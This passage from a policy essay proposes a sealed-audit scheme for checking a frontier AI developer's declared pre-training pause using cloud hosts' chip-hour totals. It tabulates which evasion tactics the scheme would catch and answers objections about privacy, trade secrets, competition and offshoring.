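Several of these arrangements can be combined into a check that needs no new chips. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators from Host A and 60,000 from Host B. Like Anthropic in 2026, it announces that it will delay pre-training its next model by six weeks. An auditor can't test a promise to delay, so the developer has to turn it into numbers. It declares 161 million chip-hours over the 42 days, with 120 million for inference, 30 million for training existing models, and 11 million for idle and broken machines. It also declares that no training job will exceed 10²⁵ operations.

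At the peak speed and utilisation used in the earlier examples, 10²⁵ operations take about 8 million chip-hours, and a new model that needs 10²⁶ operations takes about 82 million.

The check then runs as follows:

1. The neutral body picks an auditor with no ties to the developer or either host. The auditor publishes an encryption key that anyone can use to lock a file but only the auditor can use to unlock one.
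2. The developer locks its declaration with the key and sends it to the neutral body.
3. Every day, each host adds up the chip-hours it supplied and the chip-hours that looked like training, and notes the largest group of chips that worked in step. It signs these totals, locks them and sends them to the neutral body, which records the time and can't read them.
4. When the pause ends, the auditor opens the files, adds the two hosts' totals and compares them with the declaration.
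5. The auditor publishes whether the figures agree, but not the figures themselves.

Even an honest developer's figures won't match the hosts' exactly. If the error rates from the best experiment with GPU readings applied to chip-hours, the hosts would miss about 1 per cent of the training and wrongly flag about 3 per cent of the inference. They would count about 33 million chip-hours of training instead of 30 million. The auditor might allow a gap of 5 million, which would let a developer hide about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of a frontier run.

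| What the developer actually does | What the auditor finds | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trains the new model on Host A, in place of inference | About 112 million training hours instead of 33 million | Yes |
| Uses 29 million training hours at each host | About 60 million in total, though neither host alone exceeds 30 million | Yes, by adding |
| Disguises training as inference | Perhaps too little traffic leaving the data centres | Sometimes |
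| Persuades Host A to understate its totals | A mismatch with Host A's electricity bill, if the auditor gets it | Sometimes |
| Trains the new model with a host it did not declare | Matching totals | No |
| Spends its 30 million declared training hours on the new model, in small jobs | Matching totals | No |
| Pauses because its chips are late, and says the reason is safety | Matching totals | No |

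The undeclared host is the most serious gap, since one large site could finish the whole run during the pause. Capacity on that scale costs a lot of money, so the auditor could look for such a host by comparing the developer's payments with the hosts it declared. Chip makers could name other companies that had recently bought enough accelerators for such a run.

Training the new model in small jobs is harder to catch. The declared hours would allow about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a third of the new run, and the hosts would see nothing unusual. But somebody at the developer would know. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think the programmes' success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are. Interviewing a few of the developer's engineers would take the auditor a day or two.

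Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access, such as inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector could visit Host B and count its machines on the day a suspicious total arrived.

### Objections and replies

Critics could object that hosts would end up watching ordinary customers. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they would limit it to customers running thousands of chips for months. At $2 an hour, 5,000 chips cost about $22 million for three months, so nearly all hospitals, universities and small companies would fall outside the limit. Governments can lower such a limit later, and the November export rule already applies at about 750 H100s. The Senate bill with a 10²⁶-operation threshold sensibly guards against this by requiring a vote in Congress before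 the Energy Secretary could change its definition.

Developers would worry about leaks of trade secrets, such as the timing of a training run. In the sealed design, a thief would need both the neutral body's files and the auditor's key. Each host already knows its own part of the total, so the auditor is the only new party who sees all of it. An auditor who later joins another developer would take that knowledge along, but a waiting period between the two jobs would let most of it go out of date.

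Fixed duties also tend to favour big companies. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warns of "regulatory moats" around AI audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Heim and colleagues expected rules for hosts to have only a limited effect on competition, because they would cover only hosts that can support very large AI jobs. The figures mostly support this. A host with 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour can take in about $175 million a year, so a $1 million reporting team would cost less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The same team would still cost Amazon a far smaller share of its revenue, and a regulator could help small hosts by giving them the reporting software.

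The strongest objection is that developers can move their work into data centres of their own, as Anthropic is starting to do with leased chips. Heim and colleagues' rules would cover those sites too, but the developer would be measuring its own pause, and a regulator would have to trust its totals. To check them, the regulator would need its own power meter, signed counts from the chips or inspectors in the building.

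Developers could also move abroad, and Heim and colleagues accept that oversight through hosts will fail unless other countries adopt it too. The US has some leverage because most frontier developers want American chips. A future export licence could require foreign data centres to send sealed totals.
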